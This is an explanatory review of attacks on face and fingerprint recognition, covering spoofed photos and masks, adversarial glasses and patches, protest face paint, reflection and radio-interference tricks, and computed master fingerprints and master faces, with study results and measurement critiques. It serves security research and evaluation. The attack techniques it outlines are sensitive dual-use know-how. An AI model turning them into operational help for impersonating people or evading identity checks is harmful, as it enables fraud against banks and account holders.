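# Attacks on face and fingerprint recognition, and the case for testing it continuously

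## How biometric matching works and where it can be attacked

In biometric recognition, machines recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, most often by the face or fingerprint. People use it to unlock phones, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passports, and banks use it in apps to check whether a new customer is the person on the identity card. The software has become very accurate. *Deeply Vulnerable* (Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2017) already listed several neural networks that were more than 99% accurate on a standard set of photos taken in uncontrolled conditions.

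That figure describes people who use the system as intended, so it doesn't show how the system responds when someone holds up a picture of the account holder. Ramachandra and Busch (2017) point out in *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems* that an attacker can often copy a victim's face from a social network or photograph it from a distance without the victim noticing.

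### From the camera to the decision

Suppose a bank asks a customer for a photo of an identity card and then for a selfie. The phone's camera captures an image or a few seconds of video. Software then finds the face, crops it and straightens it. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, rotated and scaled each picture so that the line between the eyes was horizontal and had a fixed length. These steps determine which face the rest of the system will compare. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, ran three face detectors on images of people wearing T-shirts with a face printed on them, and the detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time.

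The system next checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. This step is called liveness detection, or presentation attack detection (PAD) in standards, and some systems run it alongside the matching. A passive detector uses only the captured images and may pick up traces such as the interference patterns a screen leaves in a photo. An active detector prompts the customer to blink or turn their head.

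A neural network then turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are far apart. The three networks that Mohammadi and colleagues tested produce embeddings of 4,096, 256 and 128 numbers. The bank has also computed an embedding from the photo on the card and stored it as a reference, called the template. Fingerprint systems follow the same steps, though many build the template from minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks.

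The matcher compares the new embedding with the template. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity (A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. The system accepts the customer if the score exceeds a preset threshold.

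The bank's check is verification, or one-to-one comparison. The customer claims an identity, and the matcher compares the selfie with that identity's template. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the system compares a face with every template in a gallery, such as a police watchlist, without needing a claimed identity. It returns the templates that score high enough.

### Moving the threshold

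Two photos of the same person can differ a lot, and two strangers can look alike, so any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects.

In an invented example, ten genuine users score 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.48 against their own templates. Ten other people score 0.55, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.03 against templates that are not theirs.

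| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.65 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Real systems have the same trade-off at much lower error rates. For the face matcher in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020), a threshold with an FMR of 0.01% gave an FNMR of 0.083%. Lowering the FMR to 0.001% raised the FNMR to 6.274%, which means about 75 times as many rejected users. Testers commonly choose the threshold using one group of people, either where the two error rates are equal or at a fixed FMR, and then measure the errors on a different group.

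Identification needs a stricter threshold than verification because each search makes many comparisons, and any of them can produce a false match. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, a search through a gallery of 10,000 strangers would return at least one false match about 63% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### Zero-effort impostors and real attackers

The false matches in these figures come from "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own faces while the system compares them with someone else's template. The FMR therefore measures how often strangers' faces happen to be similar enough to match.

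An attacker with a good photo of the right person does not depend on that coincidence. The matcher exists to give a high score to two images of one person whatever the lighting, the camera or the age of the picture, and a photo of a photo is one more image of that person. By the matcher's own criterion it is right to accept it. If ten attackers in the invented example hold up photos of the genuine users, their scores might fall like this:

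| Score | Genuine users | Zero-effort impostors | Photos of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A threshold can easily separate the genuine users from the zero-effort impostors, but any threshold strict enough to reject the photos would also reject the genuine users.

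*Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (Fang, Damer and colleagues, 2021) plots such score distributions from real data. The researchers took selfie videos that 47 people had recorded at home, made printed and on-screen copies, and ran the originals and copies through three matchers with the threshold set at an FMR of 1%. ArcFace, the most accurate matcher, accepted 100% of the genuine samples and 98.40% of the copies of unmasked faces. The scores of genuine users and attacks almost coincided, while zero-effort impostors scored lower.

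Mohammadi and colleagues had found much the same four years earlier with five matchers and three public collections of attacks. The neural networks always accepted more than 90% of the attacks, and often more than 98%. They attribute this to the networks compensating for the differences between a live face and a copy. The networks had not been trained to tell the two apart, and a network that has learned to ignore the effects of poor light and a cheap camera will also ignore much of what printing does to a face. They also cite a European research project, TABULA RASA, which found that more accurate matchers tended to be more vulnerable.

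This correlation needs some care, since the less vulnerable matchers are often just poor at recognising anybody. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, SphereFace accepted only 66.31% of the unmasked copies, but also only 75.85% of the genuine samples. One way to account for this is the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC added to their testing standard in 2023. In the makeup study, it equals the share of attacks accepted plus the share of genuine users rejected. Calculated the same way, the rate is about 90% for SphereFace and 98.4% for ArcFace, a much smaller gap than the one between their raw acceptance rates.

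A strict threshold does help against poor likenesses. In the makeup study, people who used cosmetics to resemble someone else scored 0.168 on average, compared with 0.057 for zero-effort impostors and 0.945 for genuine users. The matcher accepted 17% of these attacks at an FMR of 1%, about 2% at 0.01%, and none at 0.001%. Ibsen and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier study of custom silicone masks of eight people. Two commercial matchers accepted at most 28.20% of the masks at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, and rejected them at 0.01%. A low FMR is therefore some evidence of security against an attacker who only roughly resembles the victim, but almost none against one who has the victim's picture. Stopping the latter depends almost entirely on liveness detection.

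### Points of attack along the chain

Holding a picture up to the camera is only one way to attack a biometric system. In *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001), IBM researchers Ratha, Connell and Bolle sorted attacks by the part of the system they target. According to a summary by Veridium, an authentication company, their list begins with presenting a fake trait to the sensor, replaying old data, overriding the feature extractor (the component that computes the embedding), and replacing genuine features with synthetic ones.

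The standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 maps the same chain with nine points, which Ramachandra and Busch go through in order. An attacker can:

1. present an artefact to the sensor;
2. replace the captured sample with a fake one;
3. tamper with the feature extractor;
4. replace the features that it produces;
5. override the matcher so that it returns a score of the attacker's choosing;
6. replace the stored template;
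7. alter the template on its way to the matcher;
8. intercept and corrupt the score;
9. override the final decision.

Ramachandra and Busch concentrate on the sensor because an attack there is easy to carry out and requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. In their account, the other points all concern the integrity of the system, so ordinary computer security might be expected to protect them. That protection is less certain at the second point when the check is done remotely. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that on personal devices a virtual camera, which is software that poses as a camera, is hard to tell from the physical one. The bank does not control the customer's phone, so it cannot assume that the images it receives came from a physical camera.

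Six kinds of attack have drawn enough measurement to compare, and they enter the chain at different places.

| Attack | Where it enters | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patterns, computed to change a matcher's output | At the sensor, if someone wears or shows the pattern; after it, if the pattern is in the image file | Errors in how the network maps images to embeddings |
| Inputs computed to match | At the sensor as an artefact, or after it as an image | Templates that one input can match in large numbers, or templates that have leaked |
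| Morphed passport photos, blended from two or more faces | At enrolment, as the reference image | The tolerance that lets a matcher accept an imperfect likeness |
| Photos, screens and masks | At the sensor | The matcher's inability to tell a copy from a live face |
| Fake fingerprints | At the sensor | The same inability, with ridges in place of faces |
| Fake video fed past the camera | Between the sensor and the rest of the system | The system's trust in its own camera |

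Morphs don't fit the nine-point map well. At its sixth point, an attacker replaces a genuine template, but with a morph, the passport office itself accepts the doctored photo and issues the document. Attacks that use inputs rebuilt from a leaked template are also hard to place at a single point, because the template leaks from the database but the attacker may use the rebuilt input at the sensor.

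### What the attacker wants and knows

Attackers aim either to impersonate someone or to evade recognition. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept him as a particular other person, or sometimes as anyone who is enrolled. In evasion, he wants to avoid being recognised as himself. Ramachandra and Busch describe a young passenger from Hong Kong who boarded a plane to Canada in a silicone mask of an old man. Someone on a watchlist has a reason to evade, as does someone who wants to enrol a second time under a new name. An impersonator has to push a score above the threshold, while an evader has to keep every relevant score below it, so raising the threshold to stop impersonation makes evasion easier.

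The attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much. A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an image will move the embedding. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the output. The output may be a score, which shows whether the last change helped, or just a yes or no, which reveals far less. Many commercial systems also limit the number of attempts.

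A black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the target model, can compute an attack on a model they do have access to and try the result on the target. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Transfer is plausible because different networks learn the same task, often from similar photos, and may share weaknesses, but how well it works for a given pair of models has to be tested. An ordinary photo of the victim doesn't rely on transfer, because any competent matcher will detect the resemblance.

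### Measuring liveness detection

Liveness detection has its own threshold, separate from the matcher's, and two error rates. The governing standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). The attack miss rate, which the standard calls the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The false alarm rate, or bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine samples that it classifies as attacks.

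Ngan and colleagues write the two as functions of the threshold T. Their detectors return a score between −1 and +1, and a higher score means a more suspicious sample. With attack scores p₁ to p_P and genuine scores b₁ to b_N:

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) Σ H(pᵢ − T)

BPCER(T) = (1/N) Σ H(bᵢ − T)

H is 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts the samples that the detector flags. If the software fails to process an image, NIST scores the image as a detected attack, so failures on ordinary selfies count as false alarms.

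Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more customers, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Ngan and colleagues therefore fix one and report the other. They give the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 1% for a border gate, where queues are long and attackers are few. They give the false alarm rate at a miss rate of 1% for access to a bank account, where fraud is expensive.

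The standard defines the attack miss rate separately for each type of attack, and ISO/IEC explain why with a hypothetical example of two detectors and ten attack types. The first detector catches 90% of all attacks because it stops nine types completely and always misses the tenth. The second catches 85% of each type. An attacker who learns about the tenth type will use only that type, and the first detector will miss every attempt. ISO/IEC add that the first detector is the better choice if something else, such as a guard, can keep the tenth type out.

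A pooled average also depends on how many samples of each type the tester collected. NIST's set for impersonation held 4,573 still images of one attack type and 207 of flexible silicone masks, so pooling would give the first about 22 times the weight of the second, regardless of how often attackers use each. This matters because miss rates differ widely between types. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the lowest miss rate any detector achieved on still images ranged from zero for ordinary prints and screens to 13% for a type that NIST did not disclose.

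Reporting results by attack type still covers only the types tested. A matcher should have about the same error rates on a second large group of volunteers as on the first, because both groups represent the same population, but attacks have no such population to sample from. ISO/IEC estimate that known materials alone could define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. They also estimate that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and that even then the error rates would not apply to the next set of new materials.

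## Adversarial patterns: from printed glasses to attacks on commercial cameras

An adversarial pattern, often a patch of coloured blotches, is computed to change a matcher's output. Unlike a photo of the victim, which deceives a matcher by resembling the victim, the pattern doesn't have to resemble anyone. To a human observer, it may look like odd decoration.

In an early demonstration, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (*Accessorize to a Crime*, 2016) printed patterned spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. Their attacks were white-box. The networks they attacked gave each photo a probability for every person in the training data and chose the most probable person, rather than comparing embeddings with a template.

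Three of the researchers wore the glasses and tested them against two networks, one covering ten people and the other 143. Each wearer tried once per network to evade recognition and once to impersonate a randomly chosen person. The table gives the share of photos in which they succeeded, out of roughly 30 to 50 per session. The last column counts a photo only if the target's probability also exceeded a threshold, which about 92% of genuine photos still passed.

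| Network | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every wearer managed evasion, although wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller network. Impersonation depended on the pairing of wearer and target: four of the six pairings worked in most photos, while the other two worked in about one photo in six, and in none once the threshold was applied. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are hard for some people to imitate, and expect that better patterns would improve the results even for those pairings. With so few pairings, a figure like 88%, which comes from one woman's photos in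 one session, is weak evidence of how many attackers would succeed.

The conditions in the sessions also favored the attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept neutral expressions and changed pose only slightly. The researchers consider these conditions realistic for a door inside a building, but not for a street camera.

### Computing the pattern

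In general form, the attacker takes a photo x of the wearer and replaces some of its pixels with a pattern p:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m is 1 for the pixels that the glasses cover and 0 for all the others, so the rest of the face stays as it is. The matcher turns x′ into an embedding f(x′). If t is the target's template and w is the wearer's own, the attacker looks for the pattern that gives:

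- for impersonation, the highest average of cos(f(x′), t);
- for evasion, the lowest average of cos(f(x′), w).

The average covers many photos of the wearer, ideally in different poses and lighting, because a pattern computed for a single photo could fail if the wearer turned his head. Sharif and colleagues used the network's probabilities instead of cosine similarity, but the principle is the same.

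A white-box attacker calculates which way to change each pixel under the mask, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats both steps a few hundred times. Engineers train neural networks with the same kind of calculation, but they change the network and keep the photos fixed.

If the average also covers many people, one pattern can work for many wearers. In the follow-up paper *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network to design glasses, again for a white-box attack. They found that about five designs were enough for about 90% of people to evade recognition.

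The mask confines the pattern to the glasses because a subtle change to the whole face would not survive being printed and photographed. When the researchers let the pattern cover the whole face in the image file in 2016, every attempt succeeded with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, which people would probably not notice. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as much. Glasses cover only about 6.5% of the image, but the pattern on them can be as strong as the attacker likes.

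### Why small changes can move an embedding far

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose one unit takes in all 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and its weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative. If random noise moves every number up or down by 1, most of the effects cancel out, and the sum typically changes by about 388 (√150,528) times the size of one weight. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that all the effects add up. This changes the sum by 150,528 times the size of one weight, about 388 times as much as with random noise.

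The same arithmetic applies to glasses, which cover about 9,800 of those numbers. A computed pattern on them still has an advantage of about 99 times over random noise of the same strength, which is why it can work when random noise doesn't.

Real networks have many layers, and the steps between them are not simple sums, so the example explains only part of the effect. Sharif and colleagues describe two explanations from the literature. The older one holds that adversarial inputs are blind spots, so unlikely to turn up in training that the network never learns to handle them. The later one holds that small changes add up because networks behave too much like simple sums.

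Adversarial inputs made for one network often work on another. Sharif and colleagues therefore doubt that these errors come from overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data, since a network with a different design and different training photos would be unlikely to share them. They call the alternative a widely held conjecture. It makes transfer plausible, but it isn't enough to predict how well a particular pattern will transfer to a particular matcher.

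### Patterns for matchers the attacker cannot inspect

Few real attackers have access to the parameters of the system they attack. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial online service that returned only its three most likely names with confidence scores. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, the service was choosing among only ten people, and the researchers edited image files instead of wearing the glasses.

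In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) carried out such a black-box attack in front of a camera. Their program had access only to the similarity scores that ArcFace returned. It started with a blank forehead patch, tried out random grey blobs, kept the one that lowered the wearer's score most, and continued for roughly 10,000 queries. The researchers then tested the patch on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used in the search.

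They also tested two simpler patches, which are important for interpreting the results. The table shows how often adding each patch to photos from a public collection pushed a genuine pair's score below the matcher's threshold.

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| A stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

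The computed pattern accounts for nearly the whole effect on ArcFace, but on FaceNet it adds only 18 percentage points to the effect of a stranger's forehead. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be FaceNet's sensitivity to any change in that part of the face.

Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, in room light and in daylight. The matchers searched for them in galleries that included ten reference photos of each person. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of the video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues give no figures for people wearing the simpler patches, so the FaceNet result has the same weakness as before. They acknowledge that they tested no commercial system and that a guard would probably notice the patch.

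Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera. They computed patterns using three open-source matchers together, so that the patterns would be more likely to work on a matcher they hadn't used, and displayed them on a phone held near the lower part of the face. Five volunteers tried five patterns each, with five trials per pattern. The camera failed to recognise the volunteer in 48% of trials with one version of the attack and in 56% with a version that used smoother patterns. With three earlier attacks shown on the same phone, it failed in 24% to 28% of trials, although those attacks were mostly designed for other surfaces.

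The researchers argue that smoothing is unnecessary when a pattern is shown on a screen instead of printed, and that unsmoothed patterns are more effective. In their camera tests, smoothed patterns did better by eight percentage points, but with only five people, that gap is too small to show which kind works better. They also report, without giving a rate, that the camera still detected the person correctly when the screen was black, white or random. This check matters because the phone covers part of the face, which could itself interfere with recognition.

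All these camera tests were about evasion, which doesn't help an attacker open a door locked by face recognition. It is useful against a camera that is looking for someone, but people nearby might notice a person holding a lit phone to his mouth.

### Painted faces and the gap between simulation and reality

The largest recent test on living people used face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted a pattern that protesters could copy by hand, so they used only stripes and chevrons and let the program adjust only their width, angle and colour. They photographed 20 people in five poses and at two distances, without paint and with each of three patterns, then ran ten open-source matchers on the 1,120 photos.

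Without paint, the matchers recognised two photos as the same person with an average accuracy of 99.5%. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%. The best computed pattern lowered it much further, to 80.2%, but most comparisons were still correct. Lighting and image quality were good, conditions that the researchers think make evasion hard.

The patterns had worked far better in simulation. Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the patterns to existing portraits, and the best one cut average accuracy to 26.2%. The simulation ranked the patterns in the right order but greatly overestimated the threat. A success rate measured on edited images should therefore count as a rough upper limit until someone has tried the attack in front of a camera.

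The results also varied widely between matchers. With the best pattern, the two versions of FaceNet fell to 55.3% and 48.7%, while three matchers based on transformers, a newer network design, stayed between 90.7% and 94.4%. One of these three was TransFace, the matcher the program had used to compute this pattern, so even white-box access helped the attacker little once the pattern was on a real face.

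Several participants reported that they couldn't unlock their phones while wearing the paint. Nobody measured this, but it would fit the trade-off between impersonation and evasion, since a phone needs a strict threshold to keep impostors out. For a similar reason, the researchers also expect the paint to work better against searches of very large galleries.

In response to the worry about misuse, they point out that criminals can hide more simply and thoroughly by covering their faces. In their view, the paint makes mass surveillance more expensive but does not guarantee anonymity.

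### Reflections and radio interference

An attacker can also change the light that reaches the camera without altering the face. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a 19th-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image into the audience's view. They put the glass in front of the camera so that it reflected a second person's face from a screen, and the camera recorded a blend of the two faces. The attack needs no access to the matcher and no computed pattern. The researchers claim that it defeats the matcher, liveness detection and morph detection at the same time.

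Their figures support a more modest claim. They tested 100 identities and 8,482 video frames. With a false match rate of 1%, the five matchers assigned the frames as follows:

| Matcher | Original person | Projected person | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 26.0% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 56.7% | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 34.6% | 7.26% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 42.8% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
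| ArcFace | 43.1% | 0.00% | 13.46% |

The illusion made people hard to recognise much more often than it caused them to be identified as the projected person. ArcFace accepted the most frames, but it nearly always matched them to someone who was neither the real subject nor the projected person. A false match rate of 1% makes chance matches likely in a search of 100 identities, so the projection may have had little to do with some of these matches.

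Tests on single frames may understate the danger, since a camera captures many frames. Fitzsimmons and Czajka count a video as a success if any one frame passes, and report success rates from 2% for MagFace to 81% for ArcFace.

The researchers photographed portraits on a laptop screen, with and without the reflection, rather than living people. The three liveness detectors passed 90% to 95% of the frames without the reflection and 80% to 95% of those with it at full strength. A liveness detector should reject all of these frames, because they are pictures of a screen. Two of the three detectors treated the frames as more suspect when the reflection was present. The experiment shows that these detectors failed to catch a laptop screen, but it doesn't establish whether they would miss the illusion in front of a real face.

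Four morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the frames. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because they couldn't obtain existing ones, and one detector also missed every ordinary digital morph. They report the results for the three defences separately and don't say how many frames got past all three. For impersonating the projected person at this threshold, that share is at most about 7%, because it can't exceed the share the matcher accepted.

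Fitzsimmons and Czajka defend using a laptop by arguing that tests on people would not change their conclusions, because the matchers and detectors handled the clean pictures well. This argument is fair for the matchers, except MagFace, which rejected 14.81% of genuine samples even without an attack, but it is much weaker for liveness detection. A lit screen may also be a poor substitute for a face in a room, because the illusion depends on the balance of brightness between two faces.

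In an earlier study, *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), the same two researchers exposed an unmodified phone to radio interference, which drew faint coloured lines across its pictures. They did not design the lines to fool any matcher, so the lines are not an adversarial pattern in the strict sense, but the experiment still tests how far a change that people would mostly overlook can move an embedding.

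The phone recorded portraits of 50 people from a screen. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rate of a commercial matcher, VeriLook, rose from 0% to 22%, because it failed completely for 11 of the 50 people and worked normally for the rest. The rate for DINOv3, a general vision model not designed specifically for faces, rose from under 1% to 100%. Three face matchers got worse by only two or three percentage points, with large differences between people, and two others made no errors.

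Fitzsimmons and Czajka obtained these numbers by comparing frames from the same clip, so a disturbed picture was always compared with another disturbed picture. A phone would compare it with a clean template, and the errors could well be higher. The thresholds are also uncertain, at least for the open-source models, because the researchers set them with only 1,225 comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, that means about one false match.

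### How well defences have worked

In 2018, Sharif and colleagues tested two defences on a pair of open-source face matchers. One added labelled attack images to the training photos so that the matcher would learn to classify them correctly. The other used a separate detector to spot attacks. Both defences, especially the detector, worked very well against the 2016 glasses and against new glasses designed without taking the defence into account. But when the researchers accounted for the defence while computing the pattern, the attack succeeded about as often as with no defence.

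Choosing the right matcher seems to help, but so far only against particular attacks. After the interference tests, Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommended matchers trained with the ArcFace method, which forces the embeddings of different people apart by a set angle. The two large matchers trained this way were the ones that made no errors, though a small one made for phones did make some. But in the same researchers' tests with reflections, ArcFace accepted more frames than any other matcher, and buffalo_l, one of the two that withstood the interference, accepted the projected person most often.

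Query limits slow an attacker who has to search by trial and error. At 20 queries a minute, which Kaznacheev and colleagues cite as one cloud service's limit for free users, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours. The limit does nothing against an attacker who computes the pattern on an open-source matcher and relies on it also working on the target system, as Leonenkova and colleagues did. They informed the camera's manufacturer but didn't test any of its proprietary defences, so their 56% doesn't show how a protected installation would perform.

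A human attendant is probably a better safeguard than any of these, at least for now, because forehead patches, painted chevrons and a sheet of glass in front of the lens are conspicuous. Printed glasses are an exception. In a 2018 user study, the least conspicuous 30% of the computed designs looked as ordinary as the top half of real ones. Unattended checks, such as a bank's selfie on a phone, have no attendant to notice any of this. They can still use liveness detection, but it has fewer signs of an attack to detect than with a photo, because the person wearing the pattern is alive and present.

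### Whether matchers are becoming more resistant

The lower success rates in recent evasion studies don't show that face recognition has become harder to fool. Evasion succeeded in 80% to 100% of photos in 2016, in about half of the trials with a commercial camera in 2026, and in about a fifth of comparisons with painted faces in the same year. But the 2016 attackers had the network's parameters, and the later ones mostly didn't. The studies also used different matchers, thresholds, people and definitions of success.

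None of these seven studies is a time series, which would keep the photos, patterns and false match rate fixed while the matchers changed, and add new patterns every year. Leonenkova and colleagues compared old and new attacks on one camera, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared old and new matchers on one set of faces. In the second study, the newer transformers did far better than FaceNet, which is encouraging, but the matchers also differed in their training data, and nobody has yet repeated the test with patterns aimed at later models.

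Repeating it will be difficult. The Luxembourg researchers are not releasing the photos of painted faces, under the terms of their ethics approval. Fitzsimmons and Czajka offer both of their image sets to other groups, who could run them on every new matcher, but neither set was captured with a living person in front of the camera.

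## Inputs computed to match: master fingerprints, master faces and faces rebuilt from templates

An attacker who has no picture of the victim can compute an image that the matcher will accept. He can search for one fingerprint or face that matches as many people as possible and hope the victim is among them. Or he can rebuild the victim's face from a stored template or from the similarity scores the system returns. These inputs are complete images that replace the real finger or face, unlike an adversarial pattern, which a living person has to wear.

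### Partial fingerprints

The fingerprint sensor on a phone is small and captures only part of the fingertip. A fragment is less distinctive than a full print, so it is more likely to resemble part of someone else's print. People also touch the sensor in a slightly different place each time, so the phone stores several fragments at enrolment and unlocks if a new touch matches any of them. With two enrolled fingers and 12 stored fragments of each, every touch has 24 chances to match.

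Roy, Memon and Ross, in *MasterPrint* (2017), investigated how much this weakens the system. A MasterPrint is a partial print that happens to match a large share of other people's prints. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports some of the findings in *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* The researchers looked for prints that matched at least 4% of the others in a batch. About 92 of every 800 partial prints did, but only one of 800 full prints.

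They also made synthetic MasterPrints by moving the minutiae of a good candidate and keeping the changes that increased the number of matches. The results were lists of minutiae, which could not be pressed against a sensor. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images, then searched for the image that matched the most people according to VeriFinger, a commercial matcher. Their data held 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They used half of the people for the search and the other half for the test.

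The table shows the share of people matched at three false match rates (FMR). The first row is a calculated baseline. The FMR applies to a single comparison, so an average print compared with 12 fragments per person can match a share of people at most 12 times the FMR.

| Input | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average print, upper limit | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| One MasterPrint | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
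| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |
| Five MasterPrints in turn | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |

At an FMR of 0.1%, which Bontrager and colleagues consider a realistic setting, one DeepMasterPrint matched more than a fifth of the people, about 19 times as many as an average print could match. At the strictest setting it matched four of the 360 people, too few to tell whether it did better or worse than the older MasterPrint.

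The attack was much weaker against matchers not used in the search. At an FMR of 0.1%, the same kind of DeepMasterPrint matched 2.78% of people with Bozorth3, an older free matcher from NIST, and 3.61% with a newer commercial one from Innovatrics. Bontrager and colleagues describe the Bozorth3 result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but their baseline is the FMR for a single comparison. Allowing for the 12 stored fragments reduces the advantage to two to three times for Bozorth3 and about three times for Innovatrics. Another DeepMasterPrint, developed from inked prints, matched 23.06% of people with Bozorth3 but only 0.83% with Innovatrics, so success against one unfamiliar matcher doesn't predict success against another.

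The researchers fed image files to the three matchers. They did not make a fake finger or test a phone, and a phone maker's own matcher may behave differently.

### Repeated tries

Most systems allow several attempts before they lock the account. If a matcher has a false match rate of p, an attacker fails one try with probability 1 − p and fails n independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

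P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an FMR of 0.01%, the chance of at least one false match is 0.05% in five tries and 0.3% in 30. On a phone that stores 12 fingerprint fragments, five touches produce 60 comparisons. At an FMR of 0.1%, the formula then gives a 5.8% chance. The five MasterPrints in the table reached 30.69%, about five times as much.

The formula wrongly treats each try as an independent random draw. An ordinary impostor who presents the same finger five times largely repeats a comparison that has already failed, so he does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker with master inputs does better, because the FMR is an average over all pairs of people and his inputs match far more people than average. He can also choose each new input to match people the earlier ones missed. Five prints that each match 10% of the population together cover only 10% if they all match the same people, 41%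 if their matches are independent, and 50% if they match entirely different people.

Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, built this into their measure of success. For each print in a sequence, they counted only the people no earlier print had matched, then added up the shares. With five prints, 12 stored fragments and an FMR of 0.01%, their best search method matched 17.50% of people, compared with 4.72% for the hill-climbing method of 2017. The formula for independent tries gives 0.6%.

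Phone makers could reduce the risk by choosing more carefully which fragments to store. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) point out that existing selection methods are designed to cover the finger well and recognise its owner, but don't account for the danger of accepting someone else. They propose a method that does, without making the phone less convenient.

### Master faces

Master faces depend on people being unevenly spread through the embedding space. They don't benefit from small fragments, because a camera captures the whole face. In a group of 10,000 people, an FMR of 0.1% means that the average face wrongly matches ten others, but that average could come from most faces matching nobody and a few matching hundreds. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) includes a map of embeddings in which a master face lies in a crowded area and matches the people around it.

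Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues produced the first master faces in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). "Wolf" is an old biometrics term for someone unusually likely to be mistaken for others. The team searched the output of StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic portraits. With thresholds meant to give an FMR of 1% to 3%, the master faces matched 6% to 35% of the test images, depending on the matcher and the data.

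In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported that fewer than ten faces could match over 40% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photos from the web. They tested these faces on the same matchers and people they had used to find them. When they tested on different people, the share was 17% to 22% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

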